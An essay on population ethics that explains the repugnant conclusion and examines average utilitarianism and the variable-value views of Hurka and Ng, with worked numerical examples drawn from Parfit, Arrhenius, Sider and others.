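# Average and variable-value views as responses to the repugnant conclusion

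## The repugnant conclusion and what it costs to avoid it

Population axiology is the study of which populations are better than others when their size and members may differ. The question comes up in ordinary decisions. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, mentions whether to have another child and how much to do to stop climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain. Both decisions affect how many people will ever be born and who they will be. A population here includes everyone who ever lives, past, present and future. "Better" applies only to outcomes, so someone can think one population would be better than another and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring about the better one.

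Philosophers in this field usually describe a population by a list of numbers, one for each person's welfare, meaning how good that person's whole life is for them. Zero is neutral. Theodore Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, describes it as the point at which a life is neither worth living nor worth ending. Positive numbers represent lives worth living, and negative numbers represent lives worse than nothing. Justice, desert and shared culture may also matter, but philosophers hold them equal when comparing populations, so that only welfare and the number of people vary.

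### The total view and Parfit's conclusion

The simplest population axiology is the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. A population of *n* people with average welfare *w* has the value *n* × *w*. The main rival is the average view, which ranks populations by *w* alone. The two views always rank populations of equal size the same way, so comparing such populations cannot help us choose between them.

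Greaves points out that the total view's ranking of populations depends on where the neutral point, or zero, lies. Ten people at 5 have a total of 50, and four people at 12 have a total of 48. If the neutral point moves up by one, every number falls by one and the totals become 40 and 44, so the order reverses even though nobody's life has changed. The average view gives the same order either way. What makes a life barely worth living therefore matters a good deal for the total view, and the best-known objection to that view concerns such lives.

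Derek Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, calls the objection the repugnant conclusion. Take any population in which everyone has an excellent life, for example one of ten billion people. The conclusion is that some far bigger population would be better if nothing else differed, although everyone in it would have a life barely worth living. Parfit had already made the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Henry Sidgwick came close to it earlier when he observed that utilitarians should want population to grow past the point at which average happiness is greatest.

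A small example shows why the total view implies the repugnant conclusion. Ten people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000, and 1,001 people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1,001, so on the total view the larger population is better. If a life barely worth living has a welfare of 0.1 instead of 1, the larger population needs a little over 10,000 people. In general, a population at a low positive level *z* is better than *n* people at a high level *h* if it has more than *nh*/*z* members, and this number is finite however small *z* is.

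One can also reach the repugnant conclusion gradually, as Parfit does. If the population doubles and each person is left slightly more than half as well off, total well-being rises: 10 people at 100 make 1,000, 20 at 51 make 1,020, and 40 at 26 make 1,040. Repeating this step eventually leads to an outcome he labels Z, an enormous population whose lives contain no suffering but very little that is good. They have only what he calls "muzak and potatoes". He compares Z to a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop of milk. If the heap is big enough, it can hold the greatest mass of milk.

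Parfit accepts that the world's limited resources make Z impossible, but he denies that this rescues the total view. If only the relief and prevention of suffering mattered, the best outcome would be the painless destruction of all life on Earth, and the fact that nobody could carry it out would be a poor defence of that belief. Similarly, if Z would be worse than a world of ten billion excellent lives, a theory that ranks Z higher is mistaken about value, whether or not Z is possible.

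The average view avoids the conclusion because ten people at 100 have a higher average welfare than any number of people at 1. But it gives no weight to the number of people, which most philosophers have thought goes too far the other way. Variable-value views were proposed as a compromise. In *Value and population size*, Thomas Hurka (1983) started from the idea that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, credit him with naming these views and probably with the first such answer to Parfit. On these views, each further life at a given welfare level adds less value as the population grows, and the total value such lives can add has a limit, just as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. A population of lives at 1, however large, may therefore never reach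 the value of a population of lives at 100.

### Two principles and a proof

Philosophers cannot avoid the repugnant conclusion just by rejecting the total view and choosing the most attractive alternative. Parfit saw that two much weaker principles also lead to it, neither of which involves a sum of welfare across populations of different sizes.

The mere addition principle is the claim that adding lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. Parfit illustrates it with a past century in which nobody had yet crossed the Atlantic. In outcome A, people live only in Europe, Asia and Africa. In outcome A+, the same people live there, exactly as well off, and another group lives in the Americas, worse off than the first but with lives well worth living. The Americans' existence is bad for no one, themselves included, and Parfit thinks few people could honestly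 say it would have been better if they had never existed. The principle requires only that A+ not be worse than A, so someone who sees no value in extra people as such can still accept it.

Some will object that they have no opinion on whether extra people should exist. Parfit responds by replacing the second group with innocent people in torment, whose lives are far worse than nothing. Everyone agrees that this outcome is worse than A, so we evidently can compare a population with and without extra people. A more serious objection is that A+ contains an inequality that A lacks. Parfit allows that natural inequality may be a bad feature of A+, but doubts that it is bad enough to justify wishing that the worse-off group did not exist.

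The other principle, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng named non-anti-egalitarianism, is that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower total welfare. The name has a double negative because one can accept the principle without thinking equality good in itself, as long as one does not think it bad. Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that higher total and average welfare surely count in a population's favour, so the principle could fail only if making people equal were itself a change for the worse, which almost nobody believes. A utilitarian who is indifferent to equality accepts the principle because the equal population has higher total welfare, and an egalitarian has the further reason that its welfare is equally distributed.

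Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, proved that the two principles together imply the repugnant conclusion. Three populations show how the proof works:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 people at 100, and 9,990 people at 1 | 10,990 | 1.099 |
| Z | 10,000 people at 1.2 | 12,000 | 1.2 |

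1. A+ differs from A only by 9,990 extra lives, all of them worth living, and the original ten are as well off as before. By the mere addition principle, A+ is not worse than A.
2. Z has as many members as A+, its members are perfectly equal, and its total is higher by 1,010. By non-anti-egalitarianism, Z is better than A+.
3. Z is therefore better than a population that is not worse than A, and so Z is better than A.

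The argument does not depend on these figures. The *n* people we start with can be at any high level *h*, and the people in Z can be at any level *z* above zero, however low. If we add *m* people at half of *z* and then level everyone to *z*, the levelling raises the total as long as *m* is greater than 2*n*(*h* − *z*)/*z*. Some *m* is always large enough, as the repugnant conclusion requires. With ten people at 100 and *z* at 0.01, about 200,000 extra people are enough. With Parfit's ten billion people at 100 and *z* at 1, it takes about two trillion.

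Parfit had found the same tension and called it the Mere Addition Paradox. In his version, the added group is as large as the original one, and the levelled population is B. He leaves the result as a conflict between three beliefs that most people hold: that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that B is worse than A. We must reject at least one. He also warned against arguing that A+ must be worse than A because it is worse than B, which is worse than A. That argument rejects one belief merely because it conflicts with the other two, and the same reasoning could be used to reject either of the others. Someone who rejects the first belief should find it credible, independently of the other two, that the extra people's existence makes the outcome worse.

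Parfit still hoped that someone would discover a satisfactory theory, which he called "Theory X". Ng concludes from the proof that no theory can meet all of Parfit's requirements.

### What one can deny

The last step of the proof requires two assumptions about the word "better". The first is transitivity, which means that if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. The second is that for any two populations, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Without the second assumption, "not worse" would not imply "at least as good", and the step from A+ back to A would fail.

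Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels are among the few who reject transitivity. Huemer replies with the money pump argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small sum for each swap and end up poorer, with what they had at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a further difficulty to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who rebuilt the argument in terms of what a person ought to choose, without appealing to transitivity. The result was a situation in which every available option is wrong, which is hardly an improvement on the paradox.

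The comparability assumption looks more vulnerable. Perhaps A+ is neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good. Huemer changes the example to answer this objection. He begins with a million people at welfare level 100, raises each of them to 101, and adds 99 million people at 1. He then sets all 100 million at 3. The first change benefits the original people, so it is natural to call the enlarged population better, not merely no worse. Total welfare rises from 100 million to 200 million and then to 300 million. If each change is an improvement, transitivity alone implies that the final population is better than the first. A defender of incomparability can still reject the argument, but only by denying that a change is an improvement when it benefits everyone who already existed and harms none of the people added.

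Neither escape is available to the views discussed here. The average view and the formulas of Hurka, Ng and Sider all give each population a single number and rank populations by those numbers. Numbers are always comparable and "greater than" is transitive, so any two populations can be compared and the rankings are transitive.

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion instead, including R. I. Sikora, J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö, Jesper Ryberg and Huemer. Ng accepts it too, at least for impartial comparisons between future populations.

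Anyone who keeps both assumptions and rejects the conclusion has to give up mere addition or non-anti-egalitarianism. For some populations that follow the table's pattern, either moving from A to A+ makes things worse or moving from A+ to Z doesn't make them better.

The average view gives the former answer. The extra 9,990 people lower the average from 100 to 1.099, so on this view A+ is much worse than A. Sider reports that Hurka's theory also implies that adding a person with positive but below-average welfare makes the world worse, but only in some cases. Ng says that his own compromise, Theory X′, meets all of Parfit's requirements except mere addition, and fails that one only in the less compelling cases.

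A view that gives up mere addition is liable to imply that adding lives worse than nothing can be better than adding lives worth living. Arrhenius named this second problem the sadistic conclusion. If adding enough lives slightly above zero can make a population much worse, then adding a single life slightly below zero may do less harm, which would make the bad life the better addition. Greaves shows that the average view has this consequence, and so does the kind of variable-value view that Hurka and Ng proposed. Philosophers who don't accept mere addition can't ignore the problem either, because several of the impossibility theorems that Arrhenius proved after Ng's replace mere addition and its close relatives with a ban on the sadistic conclusion.

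Sider's geometrism keeps the mere addition principle. It gives less weight to a person's welfare the lower that person ranks among those with lives worth living, but it still implies that A+ is always better than A. It violates the other principle, because spreading welfare evenly can lower a population's value even when the total goes up.

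## Average utilitarianism

Average utilitarianism, or the average view, gives a population of *n* people with welfare levels *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ the value

V = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

If *n* people all have welfare *z*, their total welfare is *nz*, but average utilitarianism assigns the population a value of *z*, whatever its size. A large population with low welfare therefore can't be better than a smaller one with high welfare, so the view avoids the repugnant conclusion.

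Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, calls average utilitarianism the most popular theory among welfare economists, but few philosophers accept it. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, is more sympathetic than most and explains its appeal. A large total could mean that people are doing well, or only that very many people have lives barely worth living. If the average is very high, many people must have very good lives.

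### Happy lives that lower the average

Parfit imagined Adam and Eve alone in the world, deciding whether to have children. In Sider's version, each of them has a welfare of 100 whatever they do, and they can create 100 people who would each have 99. If they do, total welfare rises from 200 to 10,100, but the average falls from 100 to about 99.02. On the average view, the larger population is therefore worse, although the extra hundred people have excellent lives and nobody else loses anything. Sider thinks creating them would surely not be wrong, especially in a world with so few people.

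Arrhenius points out that for any population with very high welfare, the average view ranks a single person with slightly higher welfare above it. For example, it ranks one person at 100.1 above ten billion people at 100. The total view can also favour a single person over a crowd, as *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023) notes, but only if that person has more welfare than all the others combined. In this example, the person would need more than a trillion units of welfare on the total view, while 100.1 is enough on the average view.

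Grill suggests that a tiny population may seem deficient because it lacks culture, diversity and complexity, which are values other than welfare. To set them aside, he proposes that we imagine adding exact copies of existing lives, which makes it less obvious that a larger population is better. This may explain why two people at welfare level 100 could be just as good as 102 people at that level, but not why adding a hundred people at 99 should make things worse.

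Hurka's *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982) applies the same arithmetic to human history. Suppose past lives had averaged 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best actual lives today contain 1,000. Then a change in climate ends winter, and without ice and snow every future life will contain only 90,000. Each of these lives would be ninety times as happy as the best we know, but it would lower history's average. The average view therefore requires everyone to stop having children and let humanity die out.

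### Dependence on strangers

In Hurka's example, the only reason against having children is that people in the past lived so well. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) credits Jeff McMahan with first raising this objection to the average view in 1981, and Parfit with giving it its usual form, in which the people of the past are the ancient Egyptians. If the view were true, research in Egyptology could bear on whether to have a child today.

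Sider reports a simple version of the objection by the philosopher James Hudson, in which someone creates a hermit who will never interact with anybody. Suppose, for illustration, that the hermit's welfare is 10. If the ancient Egyptians were very numerous and each had a welfare of 50, the hermit lowers the average, so average utilitarianism implies that creating him was wrong. If they each had a welfare of −50, he raises the average, and it implies that creating him was right. Yet the hermit's life is the same in both cases, and he has no effect on the Egyptians.

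A little algebra shows how far this dependence goes. Suppose that *N* people with average welfare *w* exist whatever we choose, and that our choice doesn't affect them. They are the background population. If we add *n* people at *u*, the average becomes (*Nw* + *nu*)/(*N* + *n*), and subtracting *w* gives the change:

change in the average = *n*(*u* − *w*) / (*N* + *n*)

Adding *n* people with average welfare *u* to *N* people with average welfare *w* changes the overall average by *n*(*u* − *w*)/(*N* + *n*), so the average view counts the addition as an improvement exactly when *u* is above *w*. The existing average is therefore the critical level, the welfare at which adding one more life leaves a population's value unchanged. On the total view that level is always zero, but on the average view it depends entirely on other people's welfare. If *N* is much larger than any group we might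 add, *N* + *n* is nearly the same for every option, and the average view ranks the options by *n*(*u* − *w*). It then behaves like a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed level from each person's welfare and adds up the results.

Average utilitarianism can still imply a form of the repugnant conclusion when average welfare is negative. Suppose a million people have an average welfare of −1, and we can add either ten people at 100 or 2,000 people at 0.1. Adding the ten would raise the average by 10 × 101/1,000,010, or about 0.0010. Adding the 2,000 would raise it by 2,000 × 1.1/1,002,000, or about 0.0022, so the average view favours the lives barely worth living. The total view favours the ten excellent lives, which add 1,000 units of welfare, while the 2,000 lives add only 200. Even if the 2,000 lives were exactly neutral, the average view would still rank adding them above adding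 the ten.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, credit Bill Anglin with noticing in 1977 that the average view sometimes leads to the repugnant conclusion in this way. They argue that philosophers have overlooked such cases by comparing only whole populations, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be a test of a population axiology, because no plausible one passes. A defender of the average view can correctly answer that Parfit was comparing whole populations, and that on its own a population at 100 still ranks above any population at 0.1. However, real choices always involve a background population, so they are never comparisons of that kind.

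Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved the general result. Take any two groups that we might add, and suppose that a critical-level view with its level at the background average ranks one above the other. The average view agrees with that ranking once the background population is large enough. They also calculate how large that is. If the better group has *a* members and a critical-level score of *A*, and the other has *b* members and a score of *B*, the average view agrees whenever

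*N* > (*aB* − *bA*) / (*A* − *B*)

In the example above, the 2,000 lives score 2,200 and the ten score 1,010, so a background of 1,679 people would already be enough.

Real background populations are far larger. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year. That makes about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive now. Most small animals have short lives and many die in infancy, so average welfare is plausibly close to zero and perhaps slightly below it. These figures are speculative, as Tarsney and Thomas say, but if they are roughly right, the average view would in practice rank many additions much as the total view does.

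With a large background population, the number of future people would matter a great deal. In one calculation, 10¹⁰ people are alive now with a welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2 will live later if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a probability of one half. With no background population, maximising expected average welfare supports giving up about 0.02 of the present generation's average welfare to lower that probability by one percentage point. With a background of 10²⁰ lives averaging zero, it supports the same sacrifice to lower the probability by about one in a billion.

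One might try to shrink the background by giving simple animals less weight. But if we weight mammals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, using mice as typical, the estimate is still about 10¹³. A more radical proposal is to count only those whom our choices could still affect, which would remove the Egyptians altogether. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two agents who both follow this rule can end up working against each other:

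- An earlier agent creates either one person at 0, who dies before a later agent chooses, or one person at −1, who lives alongside the people the later agent creates.
- The later agent creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later agent ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later agent must count that life and does better by creating three people at 5, for an overall average of 3.5. The earlier agent therefore creates a life worse than nothing to influence the later choice. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome, because the average would then be 3.75 overall and 5 among the people the later agent counts.

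### Averages taken at each time and then summed

We can also keep the past from affecting the value of new lives by taking a separate average for each time and adding these averages up. Hurka showed that "average utilitarianism" covers several theories, which differ in what they sum, what they average and in which order. He distinguished six that cover the whole of human history. Four of them average across people:

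| Hurka's label | How it calculates value | Can favour the extinction of a happy humanity | Can favour the early death of a happy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Total happiness in each life, averaged across lives | Yes | No |
| A2 | Average happiness of the people alive at each moment, summed across moments | No | Yes |
| A3 | Average happiness per moment in each life, averaged across lives | Yes | Yes |
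| A4 | Average happiness of the people alive at each moment, averaged across moments | Yes | Yes |

A1 is the standard average view. The other two theories, A5 and A6, sum across people and average across times. Hurka thinks they are probably the least attractive of all.

A2 deals with the extinction case, because every future moment with happy people adds to the sum. The Egyptians' happiness also becomes irrelevant, since it affects only the averages of their own time. But A2 faces a serious objection. If almost everyone enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best we manage today is 10, and one man enjoyed only 900, his existence would lower the average at every future moment, so A2 would require us to kill him. Several writers, including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer, had made this objection to average utilitarianism in general. Hurka replies that it fails against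 A1, because killing the man would remove happy years from his life while still counting him among the people who have lived, which would lower the average across lives.

A2 also implies a repugnant conclusion over time. For any finite human history, however long and happy, some much longer one in which people are never more than barely happy has a larger sum of averages. Hurka adds a theoretical objection based on a passage in Sidgwick. Calculating happiness across people and across times are formally similar problems, so a theory that averages in one case and sums in the other needs a relevant difference between people and times to justify it, and Hurka doubts that anyone can find one. A3 and A4 average in both cases and so escape this objection, but they combine the faults of A1 and A2, as the table shows.

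Grill defends a version of A2 that avoids the implication about killing. He takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year, and sums these averages. It matters that each life counts only in its period of birth, because counting it in every year it lasted could make an early death an improvement. Suppose one person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90, and another, born in the same year, either lives to 80 with a welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48. If each life counted in every year it lasted, the sum would be 80 × 70 = 5,600 if the second person lived to 80, and 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730 if they died at 70. If each life counts only in its year of birth, the early death lowers that year's average from 70 to 69.

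The repugnant conclusion still arises over time. Five billion years of lives at welfare level 1 have the same value as five million years of lives at level 1,000, and a slightly longer history at level 1 would be better. Grill accepts this because he thinks humanity's continued existence has value in itself, and he finds it easier to accept than Parfit's original conclusion.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears found a worse problem. In their example the same three people exist in both outcomes, but one of them is born later in outcome B:

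| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Second person | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
| Third person | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
| Average in period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average in period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Grill's view ranks B higher even though everyone is worse off in B. The second person is below average in period 1 and above average in period 2, so a later birth raises both averages. Neither the total view nor the standard average view ranks an outcome higher when the same people exist in both outcomes and all of them are worse off in that one.

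Tarsney and colleagues also argue that the problem of the Egyptians arises again among contemporaries. On Grill's view, an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have had reason to care how well the Egyptians were living across the Atlantic, even though she could not have known they existed. Grill would apply his view only to future lives worth living, and he leaves open how to value present people and lives worse than nothing. That restriction doesn't help with the three-person example, where every life is worth living and all of them could be in the future.

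### Suffering

The standard average view has its least defensible consequences when some lives are worse than nothing. Arrhenius cites a case from *Reasons and Persons* that Parfit calls Hell Three. Most people have lives much worse than nothing, and the exceptions are the sadistic tyrants who make them suffer. The tyrants truthfully tell their victims that if they have children, the children will suffer slightly less than they do. Suppose there are 990 victims at −100 and ten tyrants at 50, for an average of −98.5. If the victims have 1,000 children who live at −90, the average rises to −94.25. The average view therefore implies that adding a thousand lives of torment would make the outcome better.

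Average utilitarianism implies that adding people in misery can make the world better if it raises the average. Parfit called this absurd, and defenders have no obvious reply. The objection assumes only that adding such people, with no benefit to anyone else, makes the world worse, which someone can accept while doubting that adding happy people makes it better. Grill concedes the point and gives it as a reason not to average over such lives.

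When the background population is well off, the average view leads to the sadistic conclusion that adding lives not worth living can be better than adding lives worth living. Arrhenius starts with one person at welfare level 11. Adding nine people at 1 makes the average 20/10 = 2, while adding one person at −3 makes it 8/2 = 4, so the average view favours adding the miserable life. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2024) gives a more lopsided example, starting with ten people at 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.

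The philosopher Erik Carlson has defended some verdicts of this kind. Suppose we could add either an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, or a single person whose welfare is just below zero, to a large population with a very high quality of life. The first addition would leave the vast majority of people with lives barely worth living, while the second would leave almost everyone with an excellent life and nobody very unhappy. Carlson thinks it is not unreasonable to judge the first outcome worse.

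Arrhenius suspects that the argument works because we tend to mistakenly think of lives barely worth living as bad for the people who live them. He still finds it counterintuitive that adding unhappy lives could be better than adding happy ones, but he allows that Carlson may have given us a reason to distrust such general intuitions in particular cases. His main answer is that the defence does little for the average view, whose implications go far beyond Carlson's example. He proposes a much weaker requirement, that there should be at least some number of lives at some negative level that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living. The average view fails even this requirement, because however many miserable lives there are, and however terrible they are, there is some background population to which adding them is better than adding enough happy people.

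Suppose a million people exist, each with a welfare of 100. Adding a hundred people at −1,000 lowers the average by about 0.11, while adding 20,000 people at 90 lowers it by about 0.20. The average view therefore favours adding the hundred lives of torment. Carlson's defence doesn't make that easier to believe, since the 20,000 people would have had excellent lives. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name "sadistic conclusion" unfair, because people who accept a view with this implication would still regret the existence of those who suffer. But he could not see how such a view could be true.

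Tarsney and Thomas point out that the average view is in one respect worse than any view that simply adds up a value for each life. An additive view of this kind implies either the repugnant conclusion or a strong form of the sadistic conclusion, depending on its critical level. The average view's critical level varies with the background population, so it implies versions of both conclusions for added groups.

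### Solipsism

Average utilitarianism faces a further problem when people are unsure what the world contains. Tarsney (2023), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, imagines an average utilitarian, Ava, who assigns a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, on which she is the only being that exists. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand others a thousand units each. If the world is as it seems and contains 10¹⁸ beings with welfare, the generous option raises the average by only 10⁻¹². If solipsism is true, the selfish option raises it by a whole unit, which is an expected gain of 10⁻⁹ given her one-in-a-billion probability. The selfish option therefore has about a thousand times the expected value. The problem remains even if Ava ignores tiny probabilities. Someone who assigns a 1% probability to a universe with 10²⁰ beings, and 99% to one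 with at least 10⁵⁰, would have to base her choices almost entirely on the smaller universe, because the same benefit changes the average there at least 10³⁰ times as much.

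## Hurka's and Ng's views: value that levels off with population size

Thomas Hurka introduces his variable-value view through an analogy with endangered species. Grill (2015) notes that Hurka's 1983 article opens with Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas, who all seem to have valued preserving animal species. In Sider's account of the argument, people go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because so few remain. Hurka suggests that human lives may be similar, so that once there are many people, large improvements have to come from a better quality of life.

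The comparison supports the general idea better than it supports any particular formula. We may care about the last few rhinos because the species would end with them, and that concern has little to do with how good a rhino's life is. It would also fade once the species was safe, but that doesn't show how quickly the value of additional human lives should shrink.

### Hurka's graph

Hurka presented his view as a graph of value against population size, with a separate curve for each level of average welfare. Each curve rises, then flattens toward a ceiling it never reaches, so doubling a population's size at the same average always makes it less than twice as valuable. The ceilings are evenly spaced, so doubling the average always doubles the population's value.

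To apply V1, the simpler version of Hurka's principle, we calculate the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, find the curve for that average, and read off its height at the population's size. Adding someone with below-average welfare increases value by moving us right along the curve, but decreases it by moving us to a lower curve. Where the curves are nearly flat, the loss can easily exceed the gain. This is presumably why V1 implies that adding lives worth living sometimes makes the world worse.

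Hurka accepts this consequence. His general argument for his principles is that, in a wide range of cases, their consequences are more attractive than those of either the average or the total principle. Sider thinks Hudson's argument about the hermit still succeeds against V1.

Hurka also thought that in a small population an extra person should count for more than their own welfare, so that population growth could sometimes outweigh a fall in total welfare. Arrhenius suspects that this confuses two kinds of value. Extra people may well be useful when the population is small, but any benefit they bring to others is already counted in those others' welfare.

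### Ng's formula

Ng gave the idea an exact form in his Theory X′. It multiplies a population's average welfare by a dampening function, f(*n*), which replaces the number of people:

value = f(*n*) × average welfare

f(*n*) = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*)

The constant *k* lies between 0 and 1. The first person adds 1 to f(*n*), the second adds *k*, the third adds *k*², and so on, and the sum never passes 1/(1 − *k*). A smaller *k* makes the curve flatten sooner. If *k* is 0.9, the limit is 10. Two people with welfare 100 each have a value of 1.9 × 100 = 190, and ten such people have a value of about 651.

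No population at welfare level 1, however large, can reach a value of 10, so none can be better than the ten people at 100. The same reasoning works for any *k*. A population at a low level *z* always has a value below *z*/(1 − *k*), while one person at a high level *h* has a value of *h*. If *z* is below *h*(1 − *k*), no number of lives at *z* can be better than one life at *h*, and the repugnant conclusion fails.

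Theory X′ also has a sensible implication in the Adam and Eve case. With *k* at 0.9, adding a hundred people at welfare level 99 to the two people at 100 raises the value from 190 to about 990, whereas on the average view the addition makes the outcome worse.

However, the ceiling applies to excellent lives too. With *k* at 0.9, ten people at 100 are better than any number of people at 65. A hundred people at 100 have a value of 999.97, which is more than the 999.9 for ten billion people at 99.99. A theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion this way gives almost no weight to numbers once a population passes a hundred.

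### When extra people make things worse

Suppose *n* people have a welfare of *u*, and *n* more people arrive with a welfare of *v*. The value was f(*n*) × *u*, and it becomes f(2*n*) × (*u* + *v*)/2. Since f(2*n*) is equal to f(*n*) × (1 + *k*ⁿ), the newcomers improve the outcome only if

*v* > *u* × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 + *k*ⁿ)

This level is always above zero when *u* is positive. Whatever *k* we choose, and however large or small the original population, some newcomers with lives worth living would therefore make the outcome worse. The figures below use *k* = 0.9 and an original population at 100:

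| Original members | f(*n*) | Value before doubling | Welfare the newcomers must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 190 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 651 | 48.3 |
| 100 | 9.9997 | 999.97 | 99.995 |

The last column would contain 0 in every row on the total view and 100 in every row on the average view. Under Theory X′, it starts near 0 and ends near 100.

The same figures show how Theory X′ leads to the sadistic conclusion. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, starts with one person at 100 and sets *k* at 0.9. Adding two people at 1 gives 2.71 × 34, or about 92. Adding one person at −1 gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94. Both additions lower the value from 100, but the life not worth living lowers it less, because two newcomers reduce the average more than one does. In larger populations f(*n*) is close to its limit, so Theory X′ shares the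 average view's more extreme implication that adding a few lives of torment can be better than adding many excellent ones.

Theory X′ does no better when everyone's life is worse than nothing. A hundred people at −100 have a value of about −1,000. If a hundred more people arrive at −90, f(*n*) barely changes and the average rises to −95, so the value rises to about −950. The addition counts as an improvement, although it consists only of people in torment and helps nobody else. This violates the principle that adding lives worse than nothing makes a population worse, which Arrhenius regards as uncontroversial. He also doubts Ng's claim that Theory X′ satisfies all of Parfit's requirements apart from mere addition, since Parfit rejected the average view because of a similar case, Hell Three.

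Ng sees no reason to treat negative welfare differently from positive welfare. A defender of Theory X′ could disagree, apply the formula only to lives worth living, and add up suffering in full. But this change would imply that a large enough amount of mild suffering outweighs any population of excellent lives, because the value of excellent lives would have an upper limit and the disvalue of suffering would not.

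Arrhenius shows that Theory X′ also implies the average view's version of the repugnant conclusion for additions to an existing population. Suppose a hundred people live at −50. Adding ten people at 100 leaves total welfare at −4,000, so the value is still negative. Adding 6,000 people at 1 raises the total to 1,000, so the value is positive. Theory X′ therefore implies that adding the 6,000 lives barely worth living is better. This holds for every *k*, because multiplying the average by f(*n*), which is always positive, can't change its sign. Arrhenius finds this especially awkward for a theory meant to avoid repugnant conclusions.

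### How close to 1 must *k* be?

Ng thinks that choosing a *k* close to 1 would limit violations of the mere addition principle to cases where the population is already very large or the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else. He finds the principle less compelling in those cases.

A higher *k* reduces these problems for small populations. With *k* at 0.99, newcomers who double a population of ten at 100 need a welfare of about 5, and those who double a population of a hundred need about 46. When *k* is 0.9, roughly the same levels apply to doubling populations of one and ten. Adding the hundred people at −90 to the hundred at −100 now counts as making things worse, as it should. But with a thousand people in each group, the addition again counts as an improvement. Moving *k* closer to 1 makes the same problems appear at larger population sizes.

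In an example from Arrhenius with a billion people and *k* set to 0.99, adding another billion makes the outcome worse even if the newcomers have 75 percent of the original people's welfare. He also questions whether newcomers who lower the value are always much worse off. If someone with a welfare of 1 is alone in the world and *k* is 0.9, adding a second person at 0.05 lowers the value slightly, from 1 to 0.9975. Both lives are barely worth living, and their welfare differs by less than one unit. Ng could reply that the second person has only a twentieth of the first person's welfare, but it is hard to see why that ratio should matter so much when the absolute difference is so small.

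Arrhenius describes another version, on which value rises in step with total welfare up to some limit and levels off only after that. Adding lives worth living would always be an improvement below the limit, but the objections would still apply above it.

All these replies leave open how large *k* should be for the population we actually belong to. Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, work this out from a single judgement. They expect their readers to agree that adding a happy professor in a rich country today, without affecting anyone else, would not make the whole of human history worse. They also expect readers to hold on to this judgement even if the future turns out to be vast and far better than the present. They then imagine the following history:

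| Group | Number of people | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Past people | 120 billion | 1 |
| People with excellent lives by present standards | 1 billion | 2 |
| Future people | 1 trillion | 10 |

The past figure matches demographers' estimates, and the future figure reflects hopes that humanity will last a long time. The argument requires only that the judgement about the professor would still hold if the future were like this.

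The average welfare in this history is about 9.03, so adding a professor at 2 lowers it. With *N* people already in the population, one more person increases its size by a fraction 1/*N*, and the professor lowers the average by a fraction of about 0.78/*N*. On the total view, the increase in size more than makes up for the lower average. On Theory X′, adding the professor is acceptable only if f(*n*) grows by a fraction of at least 0.78/*N*. So even after more than a trillion people, f(*n*) must still be growing, in proportional terms, almost four-fifths as fast as the population.

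Spears and Stefánsson use the function 1 − e^(−*n*/α), where α is a positive constant that must be at least about 2.3 trillion to make the professor acceptable. This is Ng's f(*n*) on a different scale, with *k* equal to e^(−1/α), so the two functions rank populations the same way. *k* must therefore be within about four parts in ten trillion of 1.

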